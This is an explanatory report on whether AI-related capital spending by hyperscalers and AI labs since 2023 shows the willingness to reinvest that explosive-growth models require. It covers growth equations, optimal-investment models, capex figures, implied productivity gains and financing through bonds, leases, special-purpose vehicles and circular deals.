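# AI capital spending since 2023 as evidence on willingness to reinvest

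## Why does explosive growth depend on reinvestment?

Since 2023 a small group of American technology companies has spent record sums on data centers for artificial intelligence and the chips inside them. Spending on long-lived assets like these is called capital expenditure, or capex. The largest spenders are the hyperscalers, firms that run very large cloud data centers. In this report, the term refers to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic develop the most advanced models and rent much of their computing power. A firm's free cash flow is the cash from its operations minus its capital expenditure. If operations bring in $100 billion and the firm spends $80 billion on data centers, its free cash flow is $20 billion. If it spends $120 billion, its free cash flow is minus $20 billion, and it has to use its savings, borrow or sell shares.

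The spending bears on a dispute over whether AI that can do all human work could cause explosive growth, as some economists and AI researchers think. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as growth of world output above 30% a year, about ten times the present rate. At 30% a year, the world economy would double in under three years. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) adds that output must exceed 130% of its previous peak, so that a rebound from a disaster does not count.

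Davidson describes explosive growth as driven by a loop in which more capital yields more output, and more output yields more capital. The second step depends on owners choosing to put what the machines produce into more machines rather than consume it. The reinvestment share is the fraction of output that goes into new productive capital, and for the world as a whole it equals what economists call the saving rate.

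### The growth equation

Today, extra capital adds less and less output because there are too few people to use it. Trammell (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, gives the example of a third hammer, which adds little for a worker with two hands. Rich countries have instead grown at roughly 2% a year by making labor more productive. Under these conditions, a country that saves more becomes richer, but its long-run growth rate does not change.

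Machines that can do every job, including the building of machines, remove the shortage. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, set out the simplest case. Let K be the stock of capital and A the output that one unit of capital yields in a year, or "how many machines a machine can build per year". Output is then

Y = AK.

Owners reinvest a share s of it, which adds sAK to the stock. Over the same year a fraction δ of the old stock wears out, which removes δK. Capital therefore changes by sAK − δK. Dividing by K gives its growth rate, and since output is proportional to capital, output grows at the same rate:

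g = sA − δ.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) includes human workers and still arrives at the same equation in the long run. The number of machines grows while the number of people does not, so the human contribution shrinks toward zero as a share of output.

Some invented numbers, reckoned in yearly steps, show how much hangs on each term.

| Output per unit of capital (A) | Depreciation (δ) | Reinvestment share (s) | Growth per year (g) |
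|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 30% |
| 1/3 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1.7% |
| 1/3 | 0.05 | 1 | 28% |

In the first pair of rows, doubling the reinvestment share triples growth, because wear and tear subtracts the same amount from growth in both. The second pair starts from a level of A close to the present American one, since Erdil and Besiroglu value the US capital stock at $70 trillion, a little under three years of output. At that level of A, even an economy that consumes nothing misses the threshold. If new machines started producing as soon as they were finished, instead of at the end of the year, the economy would still have to reinvest about 94% of its output to reach it. So explosive growth requires willingness to reinvest, but it also requires machines productive enough, or cheap enough, for the reinvested money to buy a lot of new output.

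Erdil and Besiroglu tried to put real prices on that second requirement. Their model has two stocks that investment can enlarge, ordinary capital and AI workers, and it holds technology and hardware prices constant. Growth passes 30% a year if the AI equivalent of one human worker costs no more than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the reinvestment share. They put that cost at about $15,000, using hardware prices of the time and an estimate that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. A reinvestment share of 0.2 is then enough, in line with past saving in Western countries. If the equipment wears out at about 30% a year, the share has to be about 0.4, which some East Asian countries have reached.

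The estimate is fragile, as its authors acknowledge. If matching a brain takes ten times as much computation, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the same formula requires reinvesting everything. The estimate also leaves out the cost of robot bodies. But the authors expected computing to keep getting cheaper, which would reduce the reinvestment required.

Trammell and Korinek point out that if A keeps rising because machines get better at making machines, growth speeds up from year to year instead of settling at one rate. Natural resources slow growth, since nobody can manufacture more land. But resources now earn less than 5% of income, and Trammell and Korinek find that even with a 5% share, automation would raise long-run growth more than tenfold.

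Trammell notes that once capital drives growth, saving and reinvesting a smaller share of income permanently lowers the growth rate. It does not have that effect today.

That economy does not exist yet. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a set of twelve indicators updated in July 2026, showed "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". One indicator comes close to measuring the loop. It is the share of each dollar spent on electronics that goes to owners of capital, counted along the whole supply chain. In a fully self-replicating system it would be 100%. The lab found it flat or slightly falling, although capital's share of income in the whole economy was rising.

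### Would people save more or less?

The table treats s as a number to pick. In reality it would respond to the change, and economists disagree about the direction.

The saving rate might rise because when capital is very productive, a dollar saved today buys far more consumption later. Income would also shift from wages to profits. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on wages save less of their income than people who live mainly on capital, so this shift should raise the average saving rate. Trammell adds that where nearly all income comes from investments, anyone who persistently saves more than others will end up owning most of the capital, and the economy's saving rate will move toward theirs.

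Saving might fall because people prefer to keep their living standards even over time. Those who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to consume less now. This is partly why the Stanford lab lists high real interest rates among its signs of transformation, since people who foresee rapid growth will lend only for a very high return. It found those rates elevated, but not decisively outside their historical range. Saving also depends on who owns the capital. Trammell and Korinek mention models in which retired people hold most of it. Retirees tend to spend their capital, while the young have less to save because machines have reduced their wages.

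Korinek and Suh give a formula for the share that a forward-looking household would choose in the long run under full automation:

s = 1/η − (ρ + (1 − η)δ) / (Aη).

Here ρ is the household's impatience, and η is how strongly it wants to keep consumption even over time. In the productive economy of the table, with A = 1 and δ = 0.1, a household with ρ = 0.02 reinvests 98% of output if η = 1, 54% if η = 2, and only 32% if η = 4, which is too little for explosive growth. More productive machines do not necessarily raise the share reinvested, because as A rises that share moves toward 1/η, and it can fall if η is high.

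Trammell and Korinek show that if A keeps growing and η stays below some ceiling, the saving rate cannot fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating. The return on saving eventually becomes so large that a household would turn it down only if its dislike of uneven consumption grew without limit as it got richer. This argument is strong for the long run but much weaker for the early years, when A may be modest and a low reinvestment share could hold growth well under 30%.

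### When automation can pay for itself

All of this describes an economy that machines already run. During the transition to that economy, people still earn wages, and their savings fund part of the investment in new machines. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, a working paper from October, study the problem this creates. Automation may shrink the wages that those savings come from, so a fast enough transition could reduce its own funding.

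One growth model includes ordinary capital, human labor and "artificial labour", which does the work of people but can be bought and accumulated like any other machine. Each kind of income has its own fixed saving rate. "Breakaway" occurs when saving out of the income of capital and artificial labor covers the full cost of maintaining the automated system and extending it to new tasks, without drawing on wages. Suppose $60 of every $100 of output goes to the owners of the machines, who save half of it, or $30. If upkeep and extension cost $40, the other $10 has to come from wages. If they cost $25, the owners' saving is enough and breakaway has occurred.

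Breakaway is a financing condition that no particular level of technology guarantees. An economy can reach it while people still do much of the work, or come close to full automation and still depend on workers' savings. Breakaway can also end unless each further step of automation generates enough extra saving to cover its added cost. Edhan and Hellman find that a step can meet this requirement even if it lowers total output, provided it shifts enough income from workers to the owners of machines.

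The paper is purely theoretical and does not estimate how near any actual economy is to the line. It also assumes fixed saving rates, which rules out the possibility that people who expect riches will consume more today, whereas a related model by the economist Ricardo Caballero lets saving vary with wealth. Edhan and Hellman add a test that someone could in principle apply to real accounts, by checking whether the income from the machines pays for the next machines.

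### How much investment would be optimal?

Another approach is to model how much a society would invest if it took full automation seriously, as the research group Epoch AI does in *GATE* (2025). In the model, investment in chips, factories, data centers and research provides computing power, which automates a growing share of tasks. Automation raises output, and part of that output is reinvested in AI. An imaginary benevolent planner decides how much to consume and how much to invest to maximize the present value of all consumption.

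*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of world output. Actual spending is far lower. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects $770 billion of hyperscaler capital expenditure for 2026, and Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) forecasts a worldwide total of more than $1 trillion. The planner's figure is so large because workers around the world earn something like $50 trillion a year, and if AI could do their work, reaching that point even slightly sooner would justify enormous spending.

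Potlogea and Ho tested two reasons why real investors might hold back. The first is that developers capture only part of the value of their research, since others copy it. Adding this to the model barely changed optimal investment for 2025. The second is doubt about how far automation can go. In this test, investors saw a 50% chance that AI would never automate more than 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it could automate all of them. With both changes, optimal investment fell to about 15% of world output, which is still many times current spending.

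Potlogea and Ho offer several other explanations. Investors may expect regulation to slow the adoption of AI, or governments to tax away unusual profits. Nobody knows what it will cost to automate physical work with robots. People may also dislike bets whose odds they cannot state, assume that the future will resemble the past, or follow the crowd. The model may also be wrong in ways that investors can see. Potlogea and Ho do not claim to know which explanation matters most, but they take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

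That inference depends on the model, and there is reason to discount it. With its standard settings, GATE produces economic growth of 23% in 2027, a forecast that Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. Critics also complain that it leaves out the slow spread of new technology through the economy, while some AI researchers think it is too cautious about software that improves itself. GATE is most useful for estimating how much reinvestment could be worthwhile if full automation were within reach. The gap between $25 trillion and actual spending does not by itself show whether investors are unwilling to reinvest or do not believe that full automation is within reach.

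### Three sources of money

In the equation g = sA − δ all output comes from machines, so it makes no difference whose money buys the next one. In the present economy it does. Money for computing power can come from three places:

- **AI's own revenue.** A lab pays for computing power out of what its customers pay to use its models.
- **A firm's other profits.** Alphabet can build a data center with money from search advertising, and Amazon with money from retail.
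- **Outside savers.** Investors buy shares in a lab or a hyperscaler, or lend to it.

Strictly speaking, only spending from AI's own revenue is reinvestment of AI output. Most firms in the build-out mix funding sources. According to Epoch AI, for instance, revenue and outside funding have both grown rapidly at OpenAI and Anthropic, and together they have let the two labs expand their computing power faster than the world as a whole. Outside funding can also be recorded as AI revenue. When a lab raises $10 billion from investors and spends it on cloud services, the hyperscaler records $10 billion of revenue from AI, although the money came from savings.

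Advertising profits and outside savings play the same role in the AI build-out that workers' savings play before breakaway in Edhan and Hellman's model. They can fund the build-out for years, but only while their owners expect to earn the money back from AI.

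## How much has been spent, and what must the firms expect in return?

Capital spending at the five hyperscalers was flat at about $150 billion a year in 2022 and 2023, then climbed to $381 billion in 2025. Forecasts from spring 2026 put that year's total at $755 billion. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) compiles the annual figures below from company filings and forecasts. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the guidance that four of the firms gave with their third-quarter results in October.

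| Capex, $ billions | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, spring forecast | 2026, October guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 | – |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 720–740 (without Oracle) |

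The four firms in the last column spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Their guidance and the spring forecast for Oracle add up to roughly $795 billion for 2026. Some of that depends on very high spending in the fourth quarter. Alphabet spent a record $51.4 billion in the third quarter, and Rijo (2026) calculates in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that it needs to spend another $63–73 billion to meet its plan.

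Microsoft was the only one of the four to lower its guidance in October, by $5 billion. It had forecast more than $50 billion of capex for the quarter and spent $45.2 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, attributed the shortfall to late deliveries of capacity from outside suppliers. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," she told analysts (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Microsoft still expected to spend more than $50 billion in the following quarter, so the cut is not a sign that it had become less willing to invest.

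For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects capex to "increase significantly". Meta said in a spring filing that it expected its infrastructure investment to keep rising. Microsoft publishes no annual forecast in its filings, but by March 2026 it had signed $196.6 billion of leases, mainly for data centers, that had not yet begun. That was more than twice the figure nine months earlier. Fitzgerald thinks the four firms will probably spend a total of $1 trillion in 2027, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1.09 trillion for all five. These are outside estimates, since no firm had given a formal dollar figure for 2027 when the working paper came out in June.

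### What the totals count

The companies' own results agree with the table where the two overlap. Amazon reported that its purchases of property and equipment, net of sales and incentives, rose by $50.7 billion in 2025, the same increase that Wachter and Wachter take from its annual filing. Amazon (2026) reported a rise of $66.1 billion over the twelve months to June 2026. But the five firms measure capex differently and over different months.

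Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June and Oracle's in May, so their "2025" figures cover a period that began in mid-2024, while their 2026 forecasts roughly follow the calendar year. For these firms, the two columns are about eighteen months apart, which exaggerates the one-year jump from $381 billion to $755 billion. In the spring, the three firms that report by calendar year planned an increase of about 75%, and by October they planned about 90%.

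The figures also differ in how they treat leases. A finance lease works much like buying equipment in installments. Meta includes principal payments on these leases in its capex, but the annual figures for Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle leave them out. Fitzgerald's quarterly total includes Amazon's finance leases. Microsoft's $170 billion is probably a wider measure than the cash figures in its row, because the headline number it gives investors normally includes equipment acquired through finance leases. Oracle's row understates the computing power it installs, since some customers buy the chips themselves or pay for them in advance. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the true amount could be 1.3 to 2 times the reported one when construction is fastest.

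Some of the money has little to do with AI. Of Amazon's $78.7 billion in capex in the third quarter, $51.1 billion went to its cloud division and the rest to things like warehouses. Some of the increase also reflects higher prices. When Meta raised its guidance in April, it gave more expensive components as the main reason, so part of the extra spending didn't buy more machines.

### What the AI labs add

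A lab that builds its own data centers has capex, as a hyperscaler does. xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026, spent $5.6 billion in 2024, $12.7 billion in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. This spending comes on top of the five-firm total, as does most of the capex of "neoclouds", smaller companies such as CoreWeave that build data centers and rent them out. Together, xAI and four neoclouds added about $40 billion in 2025.

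OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing capacity. According to Amazon's filings, OpenAI has committed to use about 2 gigawatts of capacity built on Amazon's own chips, and Anthropic to secure up to 5 gigawatts. At the $10–15 billion per gigawatt that Wachter and Wachter assume, the full 7 gigawatts would cost $70–105 billion to build. They also cite another economist's estimate of $40 billion per gigawatt, which would raise the total to $280 billion. The labs would pay for this capacity over several years.

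Adding those payments to hyperscaler capex would count the same machines twice. If Amazon spent $10 billion on a data center and Anthropic paid $3 billion a year to use it, the combined total after four years would be $22 billion, but the economy would have gained only $10 billion of new capital. Anthropic's rent is how Amazon would recover its spending. The same problem can arise between hyperscalers. Meta (2025) planned to meet some of its needs by renting from outside cloud providers, and if it rents from Google, the servers are already counted in Alphabet's capex.

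A lab may also hold back for reasons unrelated to return. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

### More investment, or different investment?

The forecast spending of $755 billion equals about 2.4% of US GDP, up from 0.6% in 2022. Investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5% in the late 1990s. The comparison with US GDP is rough because the firms build data centers all over the world. The spending is only about 0.7% of world output, which Potlogea and Ho's figures imply is a little over $100 trillion, compared with the 24% that the planner in *GATE* would choose. Even if all the spending added since 2022 were extra saving, it would have raised the world's reinvestment share by about 0.6 percentage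 points.

AI capital spending might not be extra saving. If other firms cut back while the hyperscalers expand, the economy is reinvesting the same share of its output in different things. Official US figures suggest that this happened at first. Private fixed investment, which covers buildings, equipment and software, rose from about $4.7 trillion in 2022 to $5.2 trillion in 2024, but fell from about 18.4% to 17.8% of GDP, although the hyperscalers' part of it grew.

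Wachter and Wachter project both GDP and total investment for later years by assuming steady growth, so their figures cannot show whether investment has risen as a share of GDP, but they do allow a rough bound. If the five firms spend $755 billion in 2026 and all other private investment stays at its projected 2025 level in dollars, the total is about 18.3% of GDP, almost the same as in 2022. If other investment grows in step with GDP, the total is about 18.9%. On either assumption, the boom has changed the mix of American investment far more than its share of GDP.

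The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026) measures individual firms' optimism about AI using transcripts of their quarterly earnings calls. It counts the positive words in sentences about AI, subtracts the negative ones, and adjusts for the length of the call. The paper calls a firm "AI-positive" if its score is well above the long-run average. Almost a quarter of US public firms met that standard by the third quarter of 2025.

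AI-positive firms supplied all the growth in capital investment by public companies since the start of 2024, while investment by the remaining firms shrank slightly. But most AI-positive firms did not raise their investment much. In 2025 the group added 11 percentage points to total investment growth, 10 of them from the largest firms, chiefly Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta.

Public companies' total investment rose by close to 11% in dollars in 2025, but only because of a handful of firms. The method counts everything bought by firms enthusiastic about AI as AI spending, including Amazon's warehouses, and it covers only public companies, which make about 60% of US business investment. It also doesn't show that AI spending displaced other investment, since the other firms might have held back anyway.

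### What the last dollar has to earn

Wachter and Wachter use the spending to work out what the firms must believe. This is an argument from revealed preference, which infers what people expect or want from what they pay for. A profit-seeking firm builds more when it expects its equipment to be more productive, so how much the firms build should indicate how large a gain they expect.

Their model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Output in each sector is

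Y = z^(1−α) K^α,

where K is the sector's capital, z its productivity and α equals 1/3. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 26%, while doubling both capital and productivity doubles it. Now and then a "boom" multiplies z in the AI sector and leaves the other sector unchanged.

Firms keep building until the last dollar they invest just breaks even:

α(z/K)^(1−α) = r + δ.

The left side is the output that one more dollar of capital adds in a year. On the right, r is the return investors require, which the paper sets at 15%, and δ is again yearly depreciation, set at 25%. The last dollar must therefore bring in 40 cents a year. As long as r and δ don't change, the ratio of z to K can't change either, so a firm that becomes 2.7 times as productive will want 2.7 times as much capital.

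The calculation runs this backwards, from capital to productivity. In 2022 the five firms spent $155 billion. If that just replaced the quarter of their equipment that wore out, they owned $620 billion of it. Between 2024 and 2027 they will have spent an estimated $2,452 billion. Let x be the factor by which the stock grows, and assume for simplicity that it makes the whole jump in the first year. The spending then has to cover one year of wear on the old stock, the expansion itself, and three years of wear on the larger stock:

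2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + (x − 1) + 0.75x).

This gives x ≈ 2.7. The stock grows by about $1,050 billion, and the other $1,400 billion replaces worn-out equipment.

In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment* (2026), Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, says this requires the firms' productivity to rise 2.7 times by 2030, and their earnings by roughly as much. Wachter considers such a rise rare for companies this large but not unprecedented. It is also much bigger than the gains economists find by adding up the tasks AI can do. Daron Acemoglu, an economist, estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity across the economy by about 0.7% over ten years. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 2.7 applies to a sector that made up only 3% of output before the boom.

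The figure of 2.7 depends on uncertain assumptions. More than two fifths of the $2,452 billion is estimated spending for 2027, and if spending stayed at $755 billion that year, the same formula would give about 2.4. If AI equipment loses 15% of its value a year instead of 25%, the answer falls to 2.2. The formula also assumes that the whole expansion happens in 2024, although most of the spending comes later. Wachter and Wachter show in slides from May that a later expansion implies a factor of 3.4 to 5. But firms may be building now for advances they expect in a few years, in which case the gain they think has already happened is smaller.

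### Three scenarios to 2030

Wachter and Wachter take only the first boom from the investment data. They assume a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in each of two years after 2027. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty.

| Scenario | Further booms | Assumed probability | AI share of output | Addition to GDP by 2030 | Yearly AI capex afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
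| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8.0% | 5.4% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19.0% | 19.7% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 38.7% | 58.2% | $3,192 billion |

Even the "singularity" scenario adds only about 8 percentage points a year to growth when spread over the seven years from 2024, far short of the 30% threshold. The moderate scenario adds less than one point a year, which Wachter compares to the information technology boom of the 1990s. In that scenario, AI capex also falls to well under half of the 2027 estimate, because the firms have caught up and only need to replace what wears out.

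After 2030 the assumed chance of a boom drops to 4% a year, which Wachter and Wachter derive from stock prices. Share prices in May 2026 implied long-run dividend growth of about 7% a year, and a 4% chance of a boom gives the AI sector that growth rate on average. The fit is loose because the dividend growth implied by share prices is for the whole market, not just the AI sector.

The model probably understates some effects because it assumes no spillovers, so cheap AI doesn't make hospitals or factories more productive. It also differs from the economy of machines that build machines. Capital in the model still has diminishing returns, and once the AI sector has expanded, each unit of its capital yields no more output than before the boom. Growth comes from random jumps in productivity. Firms reinvest in response to these jumps, but their reinvestment doesn't cause further ones.

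### Other reasons to spend

All of this assumes that firms invest to make money and judge the prospects about right. Wachter acknowledges in the Capitol Forum interview that it would be "a problem for our story" if the firms were investing simply because they wanted to.

The firms could be fighting over market share. When the winner of a race takes most of the market, each competitor invests as if it might win, and together they build more than the market can support. To test this explanation, Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each firm as though it expected to be the sole survivor. The required rise in productivity is then 2.0 times for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. Wachter and Wachter take these figures as a sign that the implied boom is large even without the race.

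That reply is only partly convincing. A firm that expects to double its sales by taking customers from rivals also wants twice the capital, even if the technology has not improved. The formula gives the same result for that firm as for one that expects to become twice as productive. Oracle's 6.1 may well reflect plans to win a much larger share of the cloud computing market, where it started far behind.

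A related motive for investing is to protect existing profits. Chittum reports that growth in Google's search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 12% in the third, amid investors' fears that AI is displacing search. If Alphabet would lose advertising income by falling behind in AI, a data center can be worth building for its shareholders even if it brings in little new income. But such an investment implies a smaller gain in output than the model's estimate.

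A firm that fears falling behind may spend more than the level of demand it thinks most likely would justify. "We want to make sure we're not underinvesting," Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts in October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025). This can be rational. A $10 billion project with a 20% chance of returning $60 billion, and otherwise nothing, has an expected return of $12 billion, so it is worth doing even though it will probably lose everything. Spending of this kind is evidence that firms take the possibility of very high demand seriously, but not that they think it is the most likely outcome.

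Managers may also pursue goals that their shareholders do not share. Meta (2026) reported that third-quarter costs rose 68% while revenue rose 26%, and that its operating margin fell from 40% to 20%. In the same announcement, Zuckerberg described progress toward "personal superintelligence for everyone" and told investors that the spending was paying off. The lower margin in this one quarter could reflect a founder chasing a grand project, but a sound investment with a long payback would also reduce the margin at first.

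A listener to the Capitol Forum call raised another possibility, that the firms count on a government bailout if the returns fail to appear. Taxpayers would then bear part of the loss, and the firms could justify the same spending with a smaller rise in productivity. Wachter, who opposes any bailout, confirmed that the model does not include the possibility of one.

Other forces would make the true expectation higher than 2.7. Cautious managers may invest less than their forecasts would justify, and firms with market power tend to hold back capacity to keep prices up. Supply limits have the same effect. Microsoft wanted to spend more in the third quarter of 2026 than its suppliers could deliver.

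## Who is paying, and on what terms?

Until 2026 the largest technology firms could pay for most of their data centers with profits from older businesses such as search advertising and office software, but that is changing fast. Fitzgerald puts the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at $209 billion in the year to September 2025 and $62 billion in the year to September 2026. About 60% of the fall came with the latest quarter, when free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta.

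*The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that Amazon's operations brought in $42.4 billion that quarter and the company spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment, leaving free cash flow of minus $34.9 billion. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts, "We can fund this plan."

A firm can be very profitable and still run short of cash. Alphabet earned $26.2 billion in the quarter, but its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion. Alphabet spreads the cost of a server over six years, so buying $6 billion of servers reduces free cash flow by $6 billion at once but reduces the first year's profit by only $1 billion. Part of the shortfall had other causes, including a European Commission fine and chips that Alphabet was stockpiling to sell. Oracle has also reported a shortfall, of $5.4 billion.

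Over the whole year, the four largest spenders still took in more from operations than they spent on capex, so they could have paid for all of it themselves if they had pooled their cash and given up dividends and share buybacks. But they plan to spend far more in 2027, and judging by the last quarter, their own cash would not cover it. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) presents a projection by economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that the build-out will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032.

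### Bonds and shares

Selling bonds is the simplest way to raise outside money. Between October 29 and November 5, 2026, Microsoft, Oracle, Meta and Alphabet raised $50 billion and €15 billion this way. The buyer of a Microsoft bond has a claim on everything Microsoft earns, whether or not the company spent the borrowed money on AI. If demand for AI fails, shareholders lose first, and bondholders go unpaid only if the whole company cannot pay. Buying these bonds is therefore weak evidence of confidence in AI. Someone who thinks the data centers will fail might still lend to Microsoft because revenue from its office software can cover the loan.

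Investors who buy new shares put their money directly at risk. In early November, Oracle sold about $10 billion of shares at $116 each, 11.2% below the previous Friday's closing price (EconoTimes, *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes*, 2026). It had raised $20 billion from shares a few months earlier. Investors supplied the money, but only at a discount that came at the expense of existing shareholders.

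### Leases and special-purpose vehicles

A hyperscaler can also rent. A developer builds the data center, and the hyperscaler signs a lease that the developer can show to lenders as proof of future income. If AI demand fails, the hyperscaler must keep paying rent until the lease ends, even though it doesn't need the building. After that, the developer and its lenders bear the loss. The lease appears on the hyperscaler's balance sheet only when it begins, which can be years after signing. Until then it is an off-balance-sheet commitment, which is binding but not recorded as debt.

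The building's owner is often a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists to own one project and borrow against it. In October 2025, Meta announced such a deal for Hyperion, a campus in Louisiana with about $27 billion of buildings, power and cooling equipment. Funds run by Blue Owl Capital, an asset manager, took 80% of the vehicle, and Meta kept 20%. The vehicle raised part of its money by selling bonds to Pimco, a large bond investor, and to others.

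Meta rents the campus from the vehicle. The first lease lasts four years, and Meta can extend it. Four years of rent would not repay the cost of the campus, so Meta also gave a residual value guarantee covering the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and the campus is worth less than the guaranteed value, Meta pays the vehicle the difference, up to an agreed limit. For example, if the guaranteed value were $20 billion and the campus were worth $12 billion, Meta would owe $8 billion, provided the limit was that high. Blue Owl's funds absorb any further loss before the bondholders do.

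Meta has paid others to take some of the risk that it will not want the campus. This suggests Meta takes that possibility seriously, even though its chief executive worries about underinvesting. The deal also keeps most of the construction cost out of Meta's capex. According to Fitzgerald, Meta will provide 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of this campus and a similar project in Texas, leaving about $33 billion to other investors.

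Some of the money in such deals comes from private credit, which is lending that funds and insurers do directly rather than by buying bonds on a public market. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lending funds hold the riskier slices of developers' debt. Those who ultimately bear this risk include insurance customers who did not choose to invest in AI.

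Van Nieuwerburgh described the same shift in a webinar for Markus' Academy, a Princeton lecture series. Hyperscalers are relying more on landlords, special-purpose vehicles and private credit, which increases leverage and makes it harder to see who holds the risk.

### Guarantees, circular financing and the labs

Chip makers give guarantees too. A smaller cloud company may borrow to buy chips and pledge them as collateral, while the chip maker promises the lender that the chips will keep a certain value. Suppose the chip maker guarantees that $100 million of chips will still be worth $40 million in three years. If the lender can sell them for only $25 million, the chip maker owes $15 million. Used chips would be cheap mainly when demand for new ones is weak, so the chip maker would have to pay just as its own sales were falling.

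SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026) describes a very large guarantee that was under discussion in July. A lender protected by Nvidia would assess Nvidia's finances more than OpenAI's.

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer or guarantees its debts, and the customer then buys the supplier's products. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, which runs on Nvidia chips. If Nvidia and Microsoft invest the full amount, their $15 billion could cover half of that purchase.

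Such a deal can make sense for both sides, since the lab gets computing power before it has the revenue to pay for it and the supplier gets a stake in the lab. The lab receives real machines, and the supplier loses money if the stake becomes worthless. But the sale is poor evidence of independent demand, because the supplier helped pay for it. The deal also increases the supplier's losses in a downturn, since its sales and the value of its stake would fall together.

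OpenAI has raised much of its money from companies that supply it. In February 2026 it announced $110 billion of new investment, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank, a Japanese investment company. Amazon rents computing power to OpenAI, and Nvidia makes the chips it uses. In August, a SoftBank company also became OpenAI's landlord (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 from a group led by financial investors.

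The labs' investors hold shares, so the labs don't have to repay them if the business fails. But the labs' computing contracts oblige them to pay for years, with money they have not yet earned or raised. The cloud companies are already borrowing to build the capacity they have promised. Oracle (2026) reported $638 billion of contracted future revenue in June, more than eight years of its sales at the latest quarterly rate. If a large customer such as OpenAI could not pay, much of that revenue would disappear, but Oracle would still owe its lenders.

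### Stargate

Stargate, which OpenAI announced at the White House in January 2025, combines all of these channels. The new company planned to invest $500 billion in American data centers over four years, including $100 billion immediately. SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations. Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX were the other initial investors. Arm, Microsoft and Nvidia joined as technology partners.

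The $500 billion was an intention, and no investor had put up that sum. Much of the project has since gone ahead through separate contracts in which other companies own the buildings or the chips. In September 2025, OpenAI said its planned sites would total nearly 7 gigawatts and more than $400 billion of investment over three years. The goal was 10 gigawatts.

The largest contract announced by then was with Oracle, for up to 4.5 gigawatts and more than $300 billion over five years. OpenAI expects to pay that amount for a service, so it cannot be added to the cost of the data centers that provide it. The lease with SoftBank's company in August 2026 covers another 10 gigawatts, as much as the original goal.

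Less of the money has been secured. EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026) reports that Oracle said in November 2026 that it was fully funded to deliver its part of the OpenAI agreement. Part of that funding is vendor financing, a form of borrowing in which suppliers let Oracle pay later. Oracle's statement covers its own ability to build the capacity but not OpenAI's ability to pay for it.

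The amount built is smaller still. OpenAI said in September 2025 that part of the first campus, in Abilene, Texas, was running. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* shows a second large site still under construction a year later. Oracle owns that site's chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI projects that by the end of 2028 the site will have computing power equal to about 5.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit of comparison. In July, ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026) said that the project faced serious risks and had yet to prove that it could be built at the planned scale.

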